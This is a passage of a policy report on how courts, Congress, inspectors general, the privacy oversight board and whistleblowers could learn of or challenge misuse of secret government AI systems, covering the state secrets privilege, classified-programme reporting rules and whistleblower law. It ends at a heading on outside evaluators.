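The men relied on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States. It requires judges to examine secret material privately when they decide whether certain surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit thought this procedure replaced the privilege, but all nine Supreme Court justices disagreed, partly because the Act never mentions the privilege. Elsea and Liu think the same reasoning would probably apply to other laws that let judges read classified evidence. If Congress wants courts to review secret AI systems, it should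 therefore say in the law that the privilege does not apply.

### The order of 6 April 2026

The 2022 decision did not settle whether the privilege justified dismissing the men's claims of religious discrimination. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that it was too early to dismiss them. The government had argued that it needed secret evidence to defend itself. The appeals court said that before dismissing the claims, the trial judge must check that this evidence would win the case for the government, reading it in private if necessary.

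The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling. It argued that the privilege excludes evidence from the case entirely, and that a judge who weighs such evidence is using what should have been excluded. Alternatively, it asked the justices to cancel the ruling and send the case back because Monteilh had recanted, saying that his sworn statements were "50-60% lies" or half-truths and that he had wanted revenge on the FBI.

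The ACLU's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), filed for the three men, replied that the government could keep its evidence secret, even from the judge, and go to trial without it. But if the government wanted to win because of that evidence, it had to let the judge assess it in some way. The ACLU agreed that the trial judge should investigate Monteilh's new statements, but said they were irrelevant to the legal question.

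In *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026), an order of a few lines, the Supreme Court granted the government's alternative request. It set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told the trial court to reconsider the case in light of the "recent factual developments". The Court did not say whether a judge must test a secret defence before dismissing a suit. The trial court does not appear to have ruled again by early December 2026.

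An agency could end most suits that accuse an AI surveillance system of discrimination if it only had to assert that it had lawful, secret reasons for targeting someone. Requiring a judge to check those reasons would at least ensure that someone outside the executive branch had looked at them.

The federal appeals court in Washington has required such a check since 2007, when it ruled in a suit by Richard Horn, a drug enforcement agent who said American officials had tapped his phone in Burma in 1993. The trial judge, Royce Lamberth, had dismissed the case in 2004, calling the privilege "absolute" (Aftergood 2006). After the appeals court revived the case, Lamberth found that the government had misled him about whether one of the defendants was still a covert CIA officer. In 2009 the government agreed to pay Horn $3 million.

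### The deportation flights of March 2025

On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to stop deporting Venezuelan migrants under a 1798 wartime law. Two planes that had already left American airspace landed abroad after his order, and officials took the passengers off. When he asked for details of the flights, the Department of Justice replied in its *Notice Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (2025) that "no further information will be provided". According to OPB (2025), the attorney general, the secretary of state and the secretary of homeland security signed declarations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that foreign governments would be less willing to cooperate if details of their dealings with the United States could become public.

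Boasberg asked the migrants' lawyers to respond, and they argued in the ACLU of D.C.'s *Plaintiffs’ Response to Defendants’ Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2025) that he already had enough information to find that officials had violated his order. In April, using the evidence he had, he found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt. An appeals panel set that finding aside in August, but the dispute continued.

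The government claimed the privilege again in May 2025, over its efforts to bring back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly deported to El Salvador. Judge Paula Xinis questioned whether officials had explained the claim adequately. The government returned him to the United States in June.

In Boasberg's case, the government invoked the privilege to resist questions about whether it had obeyed a court order. If a judge ordered an agency to stop running an AI system on Americans' messages, officials could similarly claim the privilege over the system's logs. The order would then be hard to enforce without other evidence of what the agency had done.

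### Has the government claimed the privilege in an AI case?

No court appears to have ruled on the privilege in a suit about a modern AI model, but the government has used it to defeat a suit over an alleged algorithmic kill list.

In 2017 two journalists who had reported from Syria, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued because they believed the United States had wrongly listed them as terrorists it could kill. Courthouse News reported that they blamed a flawed algorithm. Zaidan said he appeared in a leaked document about SKYNET, an intelligence programme that searched communications and travel data for possible terrorists. Leaked slides indicated that SKYNET used machine learning.

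The judge dismissed Zaidan's claims in 2018 because he had not shown that he was likely to be on the list. She let Kareem, an American, pursue some of his because he said he had been close to five aerial bombings in one summer. When he asked for evidence, the acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence invoked the privilege. In *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then dismissed the case because both proving Kareem's claims and answering them would require classified facts.

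According to FindLaw, Judge Patricia Millett called the government's position "extraordinary" at the appeal hearing because it would let the executive branch decide on its own to kill American citizens. But the appeals court never ruled on the privilege. It decided that Kareem lacked standing to sue, as Klehm (2021) reported in *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*.

A second possible example involves intellectual property. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reported that the government had used the privilege to defeat a suit accusing it of copying "object-based identification software". The software may or may not have used AI, but the case suggests that a company could have no legal remedy if an agency secretly copied its AI model.

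The privilege does not seem to have decided the suits over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, reported that one federal judge sided with the company. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the exclusion of its models on national security grounds. Under a procedure Congress wrote for some disputes of this kind, a company can get a ruling, but it may have to argue against classified evidence that the government shows to the appeals court and not to the company.

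### A citizen flagged by a secret AI system

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a classified AI system over phone, travel and bank records. The system flags a nurse in Ohio as a possible courier for a terrorist group, and agents start reading her messages. She suspects the surveillance and sues.

The nurse must first show that she has standing, meaning a real injury that the government caused. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance programme merely because they thought it was probably monitoring them. Zaidan failed even though he could point to a leaked document. An official disclosure would help the nurse more. The FBI had acknowledged in an earlier prosecution that Monteilh was its informant, which helped the three men in *Fazaga* to sue.

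If the nurse gets past standing, her lawyers will ask for evidence through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material. They will want to know whether the system flagged her, what data it used, how often it makes mistakes and whether a person checked the result. The head of the agency can then claim the privilege. In *Fazaga*, the government claimed it over the identities of the people it had investigated, the reasons for the investigations and their results, and the sources and methods used. The same categories would cover nearly everything the nurse had asked for.

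The agency would have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If it confirmed a flag, a real courier would know to change his habits, and if it denied one, he would know he had escaped notice. A list of the patterns the model detects would help others evade it. The agency would have much weaker reasons to withhold the system's overall error rate, or a rule that an analyst must review each flag. A judge could order the agency to release that information separately, although the agency might reply that an adversary could combine such facts to deduce what remains secret.

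The outcome depends on her legal claim. If she says the agency targeted her because of her religion, she will probably lose, because she cannot prove why the system chose her and the agency can say that its true reason is secret. A judge in Washington would have to check that reason before dismissing the case on this ground. This would be harder than checking an FBI agent's reasons, because the model might have inferred her religion from the shops she visited without anyone at the agency knowing. The judge would need test results and probably a technical expert with a security clearance.

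She would have a better chance if she argued that the agency had given her no fair way to correct a mistake. Gulet Mohamed, an American, made that kind of argument about the no-fly list, which the government uses to bar people from flying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* describes how the government resisted showing the judge its documents, then gave in. After reading them in 2014, Judge Anthony Trenga let the suit continue, because neither side needed the documents to argue about whether the procedure was fair. But Mohamed knew that he could not board a plane, while most people under secret surveillance have no evidence that anything has happened to them.

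### Why a criminal trial is different

If prosecutors charged the nurse with a crime, she would have stronger rights. The government can choose not to prosecute, so courts do not let it bring charges and then withhold evidence the defendant needs.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs the use of classified information in criminal cases. A defendant who expects to reveal classified information must first tell the court and the prosecutors. The judge then holds a hearing, usually in private, to decide what the defendant may use. Prosecutors can offer a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or a formal admission of the relevant facts, if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defense. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses disclosure, the judge can exclude a witness's testimony, decide an issue against the prosecution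 or dismiss the charges.

FISA also requires the government to notify people before it uses evidence from this kind of surveillance against them. The nurse could then ask the judge to decide whether the surveillance was lawful, though she might not see the secret material herself.

These protections have gaps. Prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defence present, to let them leave classified details out of the material they hand over. If agents used the AI system only for a tip and then built the case from ordinary evidence, the nurse might never learn that they had used it. The Act also doesn't protect people whom the government watches but never charges.

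### The case for deference, and proposed reforms

The government's best argument is that a judge's mistaken decision to disclose a secret can be irreversible, while a wrong dismissal usually harms only the people in one case. Judges may also lack the expertise to predict the harm from disclosure, a concern the Supreme Court relied on in *Egan*, the security clearance case. Even a private review gives more people access to the secret. The Department of Justice warns of "graymail", in which the government pays to settle a worthless claim because fighting it would expose secrets. If Monteilh's new account is true, *Fazaga* would be a good example of a false accusation that officials could not fully answer in public.

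But these arguments support careful procedures more than accepting officials' word. Judges already read classified material in criminal, surveillance and FOIA cases. *Reynolds* and Horn's case show that an official statement can leave out what a judge most needs to know. The danger may be greater with AI, because the official who signs the declaration may not understand how the system reached its result.

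The Justice Department adopted a policy in 2009 of claiming the privilege as narrowly as possible, and says it updated the policy in 2022. In *Fazaga*, the department left some claims out of its request for dismissal, although the trial judge dismissed most of those too. An internal policy is a weak safeguard because the department applies it to itself and can change it.

Members of Congress have proposed a stronger remedy, the State Secrets Protection Act, several times since 2008. The main versions would make judges examine the disputed evidence instead of relying on officials' declarations. The government would have to provide an unclassified substitute where possible, as in a criminal trial. Judges could still dismiss a suit, but only after reviewing the evidence and finding no fair substitute for it. Committees approved versions in 2008 and 2009, but neither chamber has passed one.

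For the nurse, a substitute might be a table of the system's error rates and a short account of how analysts checked its flags. She would not learn from this why the system flagged her, but it could be enough for her to argue that the agency should not have trusted the system.

Even a clearly worded law might not end the dispute over who controls such evidence. The Department of Justice argues that the privilege comes partly from the president's constitutional duties. If the Supreme Court agreed, a future administration could refuse to show a judge the evidence even after Congress had ordered it to.

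## What would Congress be told about a secret AI programme?

If officials obeyed the law, some members of Congress would learn that a secret AI programme existed. There might be as few as four of them, and they might have to judge it without help from their staff. Classification does not legally bar Congress from learning about a programme, but several statutes let the executive branch tell fewer people about its most sensitive work.

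### Why classification does not exclude Congress

Holding office gives members of Congress access to classified information without a security clearance, but their aides need one. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The Act gives officials no authority to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure.

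FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress. The government therefore could not use the exemptions it claimed against Protect Democracy in October 2026 to refuse a committee's request for the AI review framework.

A president can still refuse to give Congress information. Presidents of both parties have claimed a constitutional power to protect military secrets and confidential advice, and committees usually bargain for access instead of going to court. Most members of Congress do not sit on an intelligence committee, and they generally need such a committee's permission to read its secret files.

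### How access narrows

The number of members who learn about a programme depends on which law covers it. The committee totals below are approximate because committee sizes change with each Congress.

| Type of programme | Who learns of it | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access programme | Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers | About 170 |
| Intelligence activity or ordinary covert action | Both intelligence committees | Just over 40 |
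| Details of a "waived" special access programme | Chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees and defence spending subcommittees | At most 12 |
| Restricted covert action | The "Gang of Eight" | 8, plus any leaders the president adds |
| Sensitive programme that no other reporting law covers | Party leaders in both chambers | 4 |

A special access programme is a classified programme that officials restrict more tightly than its classification level alone requires. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of a new one and wait 30 days before starting it. The same statute requires yearly reports on each programme's purpose, milestones and costs, but a note in the Code gives 31 December 2021 as the end date for this requirement.

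The defence secretary can leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. He must then give that information and his reasons to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. This waiver does not apply to the 30-day notice, so the full committees should still hear that the programme exists, although the notice might contain very little.

The rules are looser at the National Nuclear Security Administration, where the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* lets the agency's head waive the 30-day notice as well. The agency oversees Los Alamos, where OpenAI has already installed a model, so an AI programme at a weapons laboratory could begin before most members of the defence committees heard of it.

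Congress has tried to stop officials from narrowing its access further. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal statutes, neither the defence secretary nor the director of national intelligence may cut the defence committees off from classified programmes they could see when the defence act for fiscal 2022 became law.

The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, enacted in 2022, covers sensitive programmes that fall outside the other reporting rules, including any that the president orders. It requires officials to notify the four party leaders 30 days before starting such a programme and to brief them before spending money on it. The law could apply to an AI project run from a White House office. If an intelligence agency did the work, the intelligence committees would have a separate right to know about it.

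A different procedure applies to covert actions, which are operations to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the president to approve each one in a written "finding" and normally to report it to both intelligence committees before it begins.

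In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president can limit the report to the Gang of Eight: the four party leaders and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this option to a 1980 law. The president must give the eight members written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days, he must either let both full committees see the finding or explain again why he will not. Until then, the other committee members are entitled only to a general description.

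A president can begin a covert action without first telling anyone in Congress. The president must then inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the statute doesn't specify a number of days.

Small briefings limit the number of people who could leak a secret, which is an especially strong argument for them when the secret is an algorithmic insight. But officials could usually tell a full committee what a system does and how often it fails without describing how engineers trained it.

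### What members can do with a secret

Notice does not give members a veto. They can question officials, object privately to the president or propose a change in the law, though they may be unable to tell colleagues why they want the change.

Specialists with clearances on the staff of the intelligence and armed services committees do most of the detailed work. But officials can refuse to admit them to a special access programme, and the Gang of Eight usually attend briefings without aides. A member's personal staff are even less likely to be admitted, since a representative may have only two aides with clearances.

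The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone outside Congress from questioning members about what they say in its proceedings, so prosecutors could not charge a senator for revealing a secret AI programme on the Senate floor. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private company to publish the papers.

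A member's own chamber could still punish them for revealing a secret this way, with penalties such as censure or expulsion. Officials might also stop confiding in the committee. Members therefore seldom use the protection. It also would not cover an interview with a journalist.

Both chambers also have a formal way to release classified information. An intelligence committee votes to disclose it and gives the president five days to object. If he objects, the full chamber can decide whether to release it. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to publish a memo criticising the FBI, but President Trump approved the release, so the full House did not have to decide.

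### Senator Truman and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best historical guide to how much Congress might learn about a huge secret programme. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, yet almost nobody in Congress knew that its purpose was to build an atomic bomb.

In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation into waste in war spending, telephoned Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. He asked about an enormous plant the government was building near Pasco, Washington, to make plutonium. Stimson said it was part of a very important secret project that he and only a few others knew about. Truman immediately agreed to drop the matter.

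A month later, Truman wrote to a former Senate colleague that he had heard the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. He had evidently learned more from gossip than Secretary of War Stimson had told him. In March 1944 he asked Stimson to let someone on his committee's staff look into the project, and Stimson refused.

Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June, mainly because they needed Congress to keep funding the project. By then the Army had been running it for well over a year. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee toured the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in May 1945. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

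Stimson's fear that Germany might build a bomb first was a serious reason for secrecy. But by the end of 1944, Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than all but a few members of Congress.

Officials could not lawfully do the same today. If the Pentagon ran such a project as a special access programme, it would have to notify the defence committees before starting, instead of waiting until it needed more money. But a member of Congress on another committee could still ask about an unexplained new building and get the same answer Truman did.

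### Senator Rockefeller's letter

In July 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and a few other members of Congress on an NSA programme that collected Americans' communications without the usual court warrants. Rockefeller found that he could do very little with the information.

He wrote to Cheney by hand the same day, because he could not show the letter to a typist. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or a lawyer. He kept a copy in the committee's secure offices. The programme continued, and the public learned of it only when *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

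The law did not clearly allow such a small briefing. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, later argued that officials could restrict briefings to the Gang of Eight only for covert actions, and that this programme was for collecting intelligence. She was probably right, because the statute's definition of covert action excludes operations whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. But she made the argument publicly only after the newspaper had revealed the programme.

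A member in Rockefeller's position would find an AI system even harder to judge. Suppose officials told eight members that a model was selecting people for surveillance and was 99% accurate. If it scanned 100 million people, a 1% error rate could mean about a million mistakes. A member would need to know what the officials meant by "accurate" and how they had tested the model, and would probably need a statistician to interpret the results.

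### Could an AI effort be run this way?

The Pentagon could run a frontier AI project as a special access programme if the government commissioned or controlled the work. To create one under President Obama's classification order, officials must find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that ordinary protections are not enough. They could easily make that case for the weights of a model that finds unknown software flaws.

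Training a model would not in itself be a covert action, because it does not influence conditions abroad. Using one might be. The reporting rules would depend on what the government did with it:

- If the CIA secretly used a model to spread propaganda in another country, it would be a covert action. The president would have to report it to the intelligence committees or, in extraordinary circumstances, the Gang of Eight.
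- If the NSA used a model to sort through intercepted messages, it would be an intelligence activity. Both intelligence committees should learn of it, although the law lets officials take account of the need to protect sensitive sources and methods.
- If military hackers used a model to disable a foreign power grid, it would probably be a sensitive cyber operation, which the Pentagon must generally report to the defence committees within 48 hours.
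- If an immigration agency used a model to choose whom to arrest, none of these laws would require a report. The committees that oversee the agency would have to know enough to ask.

That last gap is the most relevant to fears about unchecked power at home. The covert action law forbids operations intended to influence American politics, but it does not require the executive branch to tell Congress about secret domestic uses of AI.

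A covert action finding might also reveal little about the companies involved. It must specify whether the president expects outsiders to take a significant part, but government contractors do not count as outsiders. If OpenAI or Anthropic supplied the central technology under a government contract, this rule would not require the finding to mention it.

A very large project would probably use too much electricity to hide, as Harris and Harris noted. But Truman knew about the plant at Pasco and still could not find out officially what it was for. Members of Congress might likewise know where a government data centre was and how much electricity it used without knowing what its models could do.

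### Reports on military AI that already exist

Congress has also required some reports specifically about AI, mostly through its annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report every year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human involvement.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its review rules for autonomous weapons. The act also created a Pentagon steering committee to study advanced AI, including systems that might match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

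These duties would leave much of a secret AI programme unreported. An agency could use a frontier model to plan cyberattacks or analyse surveillance data without fielding an autonomous weapon. The steering committee may describe the Pentagon's plans for advanced AI without listing every model already in use. Congress could use the fiscal 2027 act or a later one to require agencies to report when they start using a covered frontier model, what they use it for and any serious failures. Most of that report could be classified and still be useful to the congressional committees.

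### What lawmakers have asked about the review framework

The public does not know whether any member of Congress has seen the White House framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House announced in August that it had finished the framework but would not say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that only a few people had seen it.

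The best evidence that Congress was poorly informed is a letter of 3 August from Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). The senators asked officials nine questions. They wanted to know how the government decides that a model is dangerous, which agencies decide, under what legal authority, and how a company can challenge the decision. They also asked how officials record the model changes that they informally press a company to make. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

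Among the signatories, Gillibrand sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, and Mark Warner is the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, which makes him one of the Gang of Eight. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, described "basic questions" about how the government would carry out the order. The letter does not prove that nobody had briefed the signatories, because members sometimes ask in public for facts they have already heard in private. But if officials had fully explained the process to Warner, he would have had less reason to ask which agencies were in charge of it.

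Republicans have also pressed the administration, though mostly about safety and not about publishing the framework. In September, Senator Todd Young of Indiana warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids, as Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*. In October, Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Maria Cantwell wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted federal laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified outside testers as a further check.

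That same month, two Democratic senators asked how much the AI industry had influenced the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The companies had been able to read the framework, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies had complained in September that lawmakers were trying to write rules for frontier AI without full access to the administration's own rules.

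Congress had done little to press the issue. In June, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called Congress "missing in action" and urged it to hold investigations and hearings. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed little interest in new laws. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with AI executives at the White House in late September and promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

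### After the November 2026 elections

The 2026 midterm elections made disclosure to Congress considerably more likely. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). In January 2027, when the new Congress meets, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and usually control subpoenas.

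In the old Congress, Democrats mostly had to ask for hearings. In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) to question the treasury and commerce secretaries about the president's AI policy. A Democratic chair could schedule that hearing. Warner would normally become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, where he could demand the framework and a briefing on the classified test.

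Passing a law would be harder. Warner has proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would be 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats would need many Republican votes to do either.

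The administration could also fight a subpoena. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel, in 2019 and waited two years for his testimony. A fight that long over the framework would continue past the next presidential election.

But the committees could also get information from outside the executive branch. AI companies have read the framework, and a committee could subpoena their copies. OpenAI and Anthropic already talk to Congress, and in April they briefed members on their advanced cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A private nondisclosure agreement would not normally excuse a company from obeying a subpoena, although the administration might object if the document were classified.

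The government's October claim that the framework was classified could therefore matter more in the new Congress. A committee that obtained an unclassified framework could publish it by majority vote. If the framework is properly classified, members could read it, but to make it public they would have to persuade the president to release it, use the formal disclosure procedure, or take the risk of revealing it themselves under the Speech or Debate Clause.

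## Could inspectors, whistleblowers or outside evaluators expose misuse of a secret AI system?

Inspectors general could probably find misuse of a secret AI system if they looked, but the president can fire them and some department heads can stop their inquiries. Whistleblowers can lawfully take classified evidence to Congress, but not to the public. Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to AI companies, but they study the companies' models, not how agencies use them. They would also lose most of their freedom to publish if the work became classified.

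### Inspectors general

The Inspector General Act of 1978 allows inspectors general to see all of their agencies' records, including classified ones, and to subpoena documents from contractors. The Pentagon's inspector general could therefore demand a military AI system's logs and its developer's test results. Inspectors general report to the head of their agency and to Congress, and publish many of their unclassified findings.

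But inspectors have to know that a programme exists before they can expose its misuse. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the warrantless surveillance programme that worried Senator Rockefeller until August 2002, about ten months after it began.

The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry that involves intelligence, sensitive operational plans or certain other secrets, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must report the order to Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must give reasons within another 30 days. The heads of the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security Departments have similar powers. The director of the CIA can also halt an inquiry, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. An official could use these powers to stop an investigation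 of an AI targeting system, though some members of Congress would find out.

Inspectors have exposed serious problems in secret programmes. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, finished a highly critical review of the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects. The leaders of the intelligence committees received it that year, but the public did not see a reasonably full version until 2009.

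The president can remove most of the important inspectors general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired 17 of them without doing either. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and only two cabinet agencies kept their inspectors general. Eight of the 17 sued, including the inspectors general of the Defense and State Departments.

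That September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, calling the violation "obvious" (CBS News). But she refused to reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that losing 30 days in office was not an irreparable harm and that Trump could fire them again (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She also postponed their claim for back pay while the Supreme Court considered a related case about the president's power to fire officials (Government Executive, 2025).

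By Reyes's reasoning, a president who wanted to remove an inspector investigating an AI system would risk little by ignoring the notice rule. But the firings did not end all serious inquiries. In December 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office, under an acting head, published a report criticising Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for sending details of planned air strikes over the messaging app Signal. Journalists had already revealed those messages, however, and senators had asked for the inquiry. An inspector investigating an AI system that no outsider had heard of would have much less support.

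### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress also created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Its five members can examine classified records from any agency, advise the president and Congress, and publish reports with the secrets removed. They could investigate the system in the earlier example that flagged a nurse in Ohio as a possible terrorist courier, but not a model that only chose which migrants to arrest, because that is not a counterterrorism programme. The law also gives them no right to information about covert actions.

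The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had too few members to work normally since January 2025, when Trump fired its Democrats. That left only the Republican Beth Williams, and the board needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour, reasoning that a president who could fire members at will would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

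The government appealed. In December 2025 the same appeals court upheld Trump's firing of members of two other independent agencies because they wielded significant executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory* (2025). LeBlanc could argue that his board only gives advice. But the law that created the board does not expressly limit the president's power to fire its members, which makes his case harder.

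Even a final victory might not revive the board. Felten's right to stay in his post ran out in January 2026, so LeBlanc and Williams would still need a third member. The board has continued some work. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a speech that Williams gave as a board member in April and a 2026 report on Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. But the board's only member is someone the president chose to keep, so it is not much of a check on him.

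### Whistleblowers in the government

Suppose an NSA analyst notices that the system that flagged the nurse is picking out people by religion. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees and contractors a lawful way to tell Congress:

1. The analyst reports the problem to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible.
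2. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the analyst can contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law. The Act excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so it would probably cover a complaint about religious targeting but might not cover one from an analyst who thought a lawful AI surveillance programme was too dangerous.

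Agency heads have not always passed complaints on to Congress. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that the law did not require him to forward it. Congress received it only after Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee about it. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

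Intelligence employees also have weak protection against retaliation. The main whistleblower law for federal workers excludes them. Separate rules prohibit reprisals against them, but inspectors general and other executive officials, rather than courts, generally enforce those rules.

Workers at most civilian agencies can take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In March 2025 an appeals court let Trump remove the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, while litigation continued, AP reported, and the December ruling upheld his firing of a board member. An immigration officer who reported a faulty AI system would therefore depend on officials the president may be able to replace.

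An employee who goes to the press risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, and courts generally don't let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. Even someone who starts with official channels may be prosecuted. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, told the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff that a surveillance programme was wasteful and intrusive, and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, but the case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

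### When an AI company's work becomes classified

An employee of an AI company who speaks out mostly risks money and a career. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers they feared were still legal.

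Under a 2016 federal law, employees are immune from liability for confidentially revealing a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. If the work were classified, that immunity would not let an engineer share it with a state official or her own lawyer unless they had the necessary clearance and permission. She could still go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and the standard government nondisclosure agreement must acknowledge that right. But because the work was classified, she might go to prison for sharing it with someone who wasn't authorized to receive it.

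The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bar companies from punishing workers who tell managers, federal officials or Congress about AI security flaws, violations of law or serious dangers. Sayidali and her co-authors were still urging lawmakers to strengthen the proposals in August 2026. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December.

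The Act would give workers little help with classified information. It would protect a worker's job, but it would not permit her to reveal a secret or protect her from prosecution. An engineer who used an approved route to Congress might be able to challenge her dismissal. But if officials withdrew her clearance, the company could truthfully say that she could no longer do the work.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is narrower and mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and no state can authorise someone to reveal federal secrets.

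Congress might override such state laws anyway. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June House proposal to do so, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

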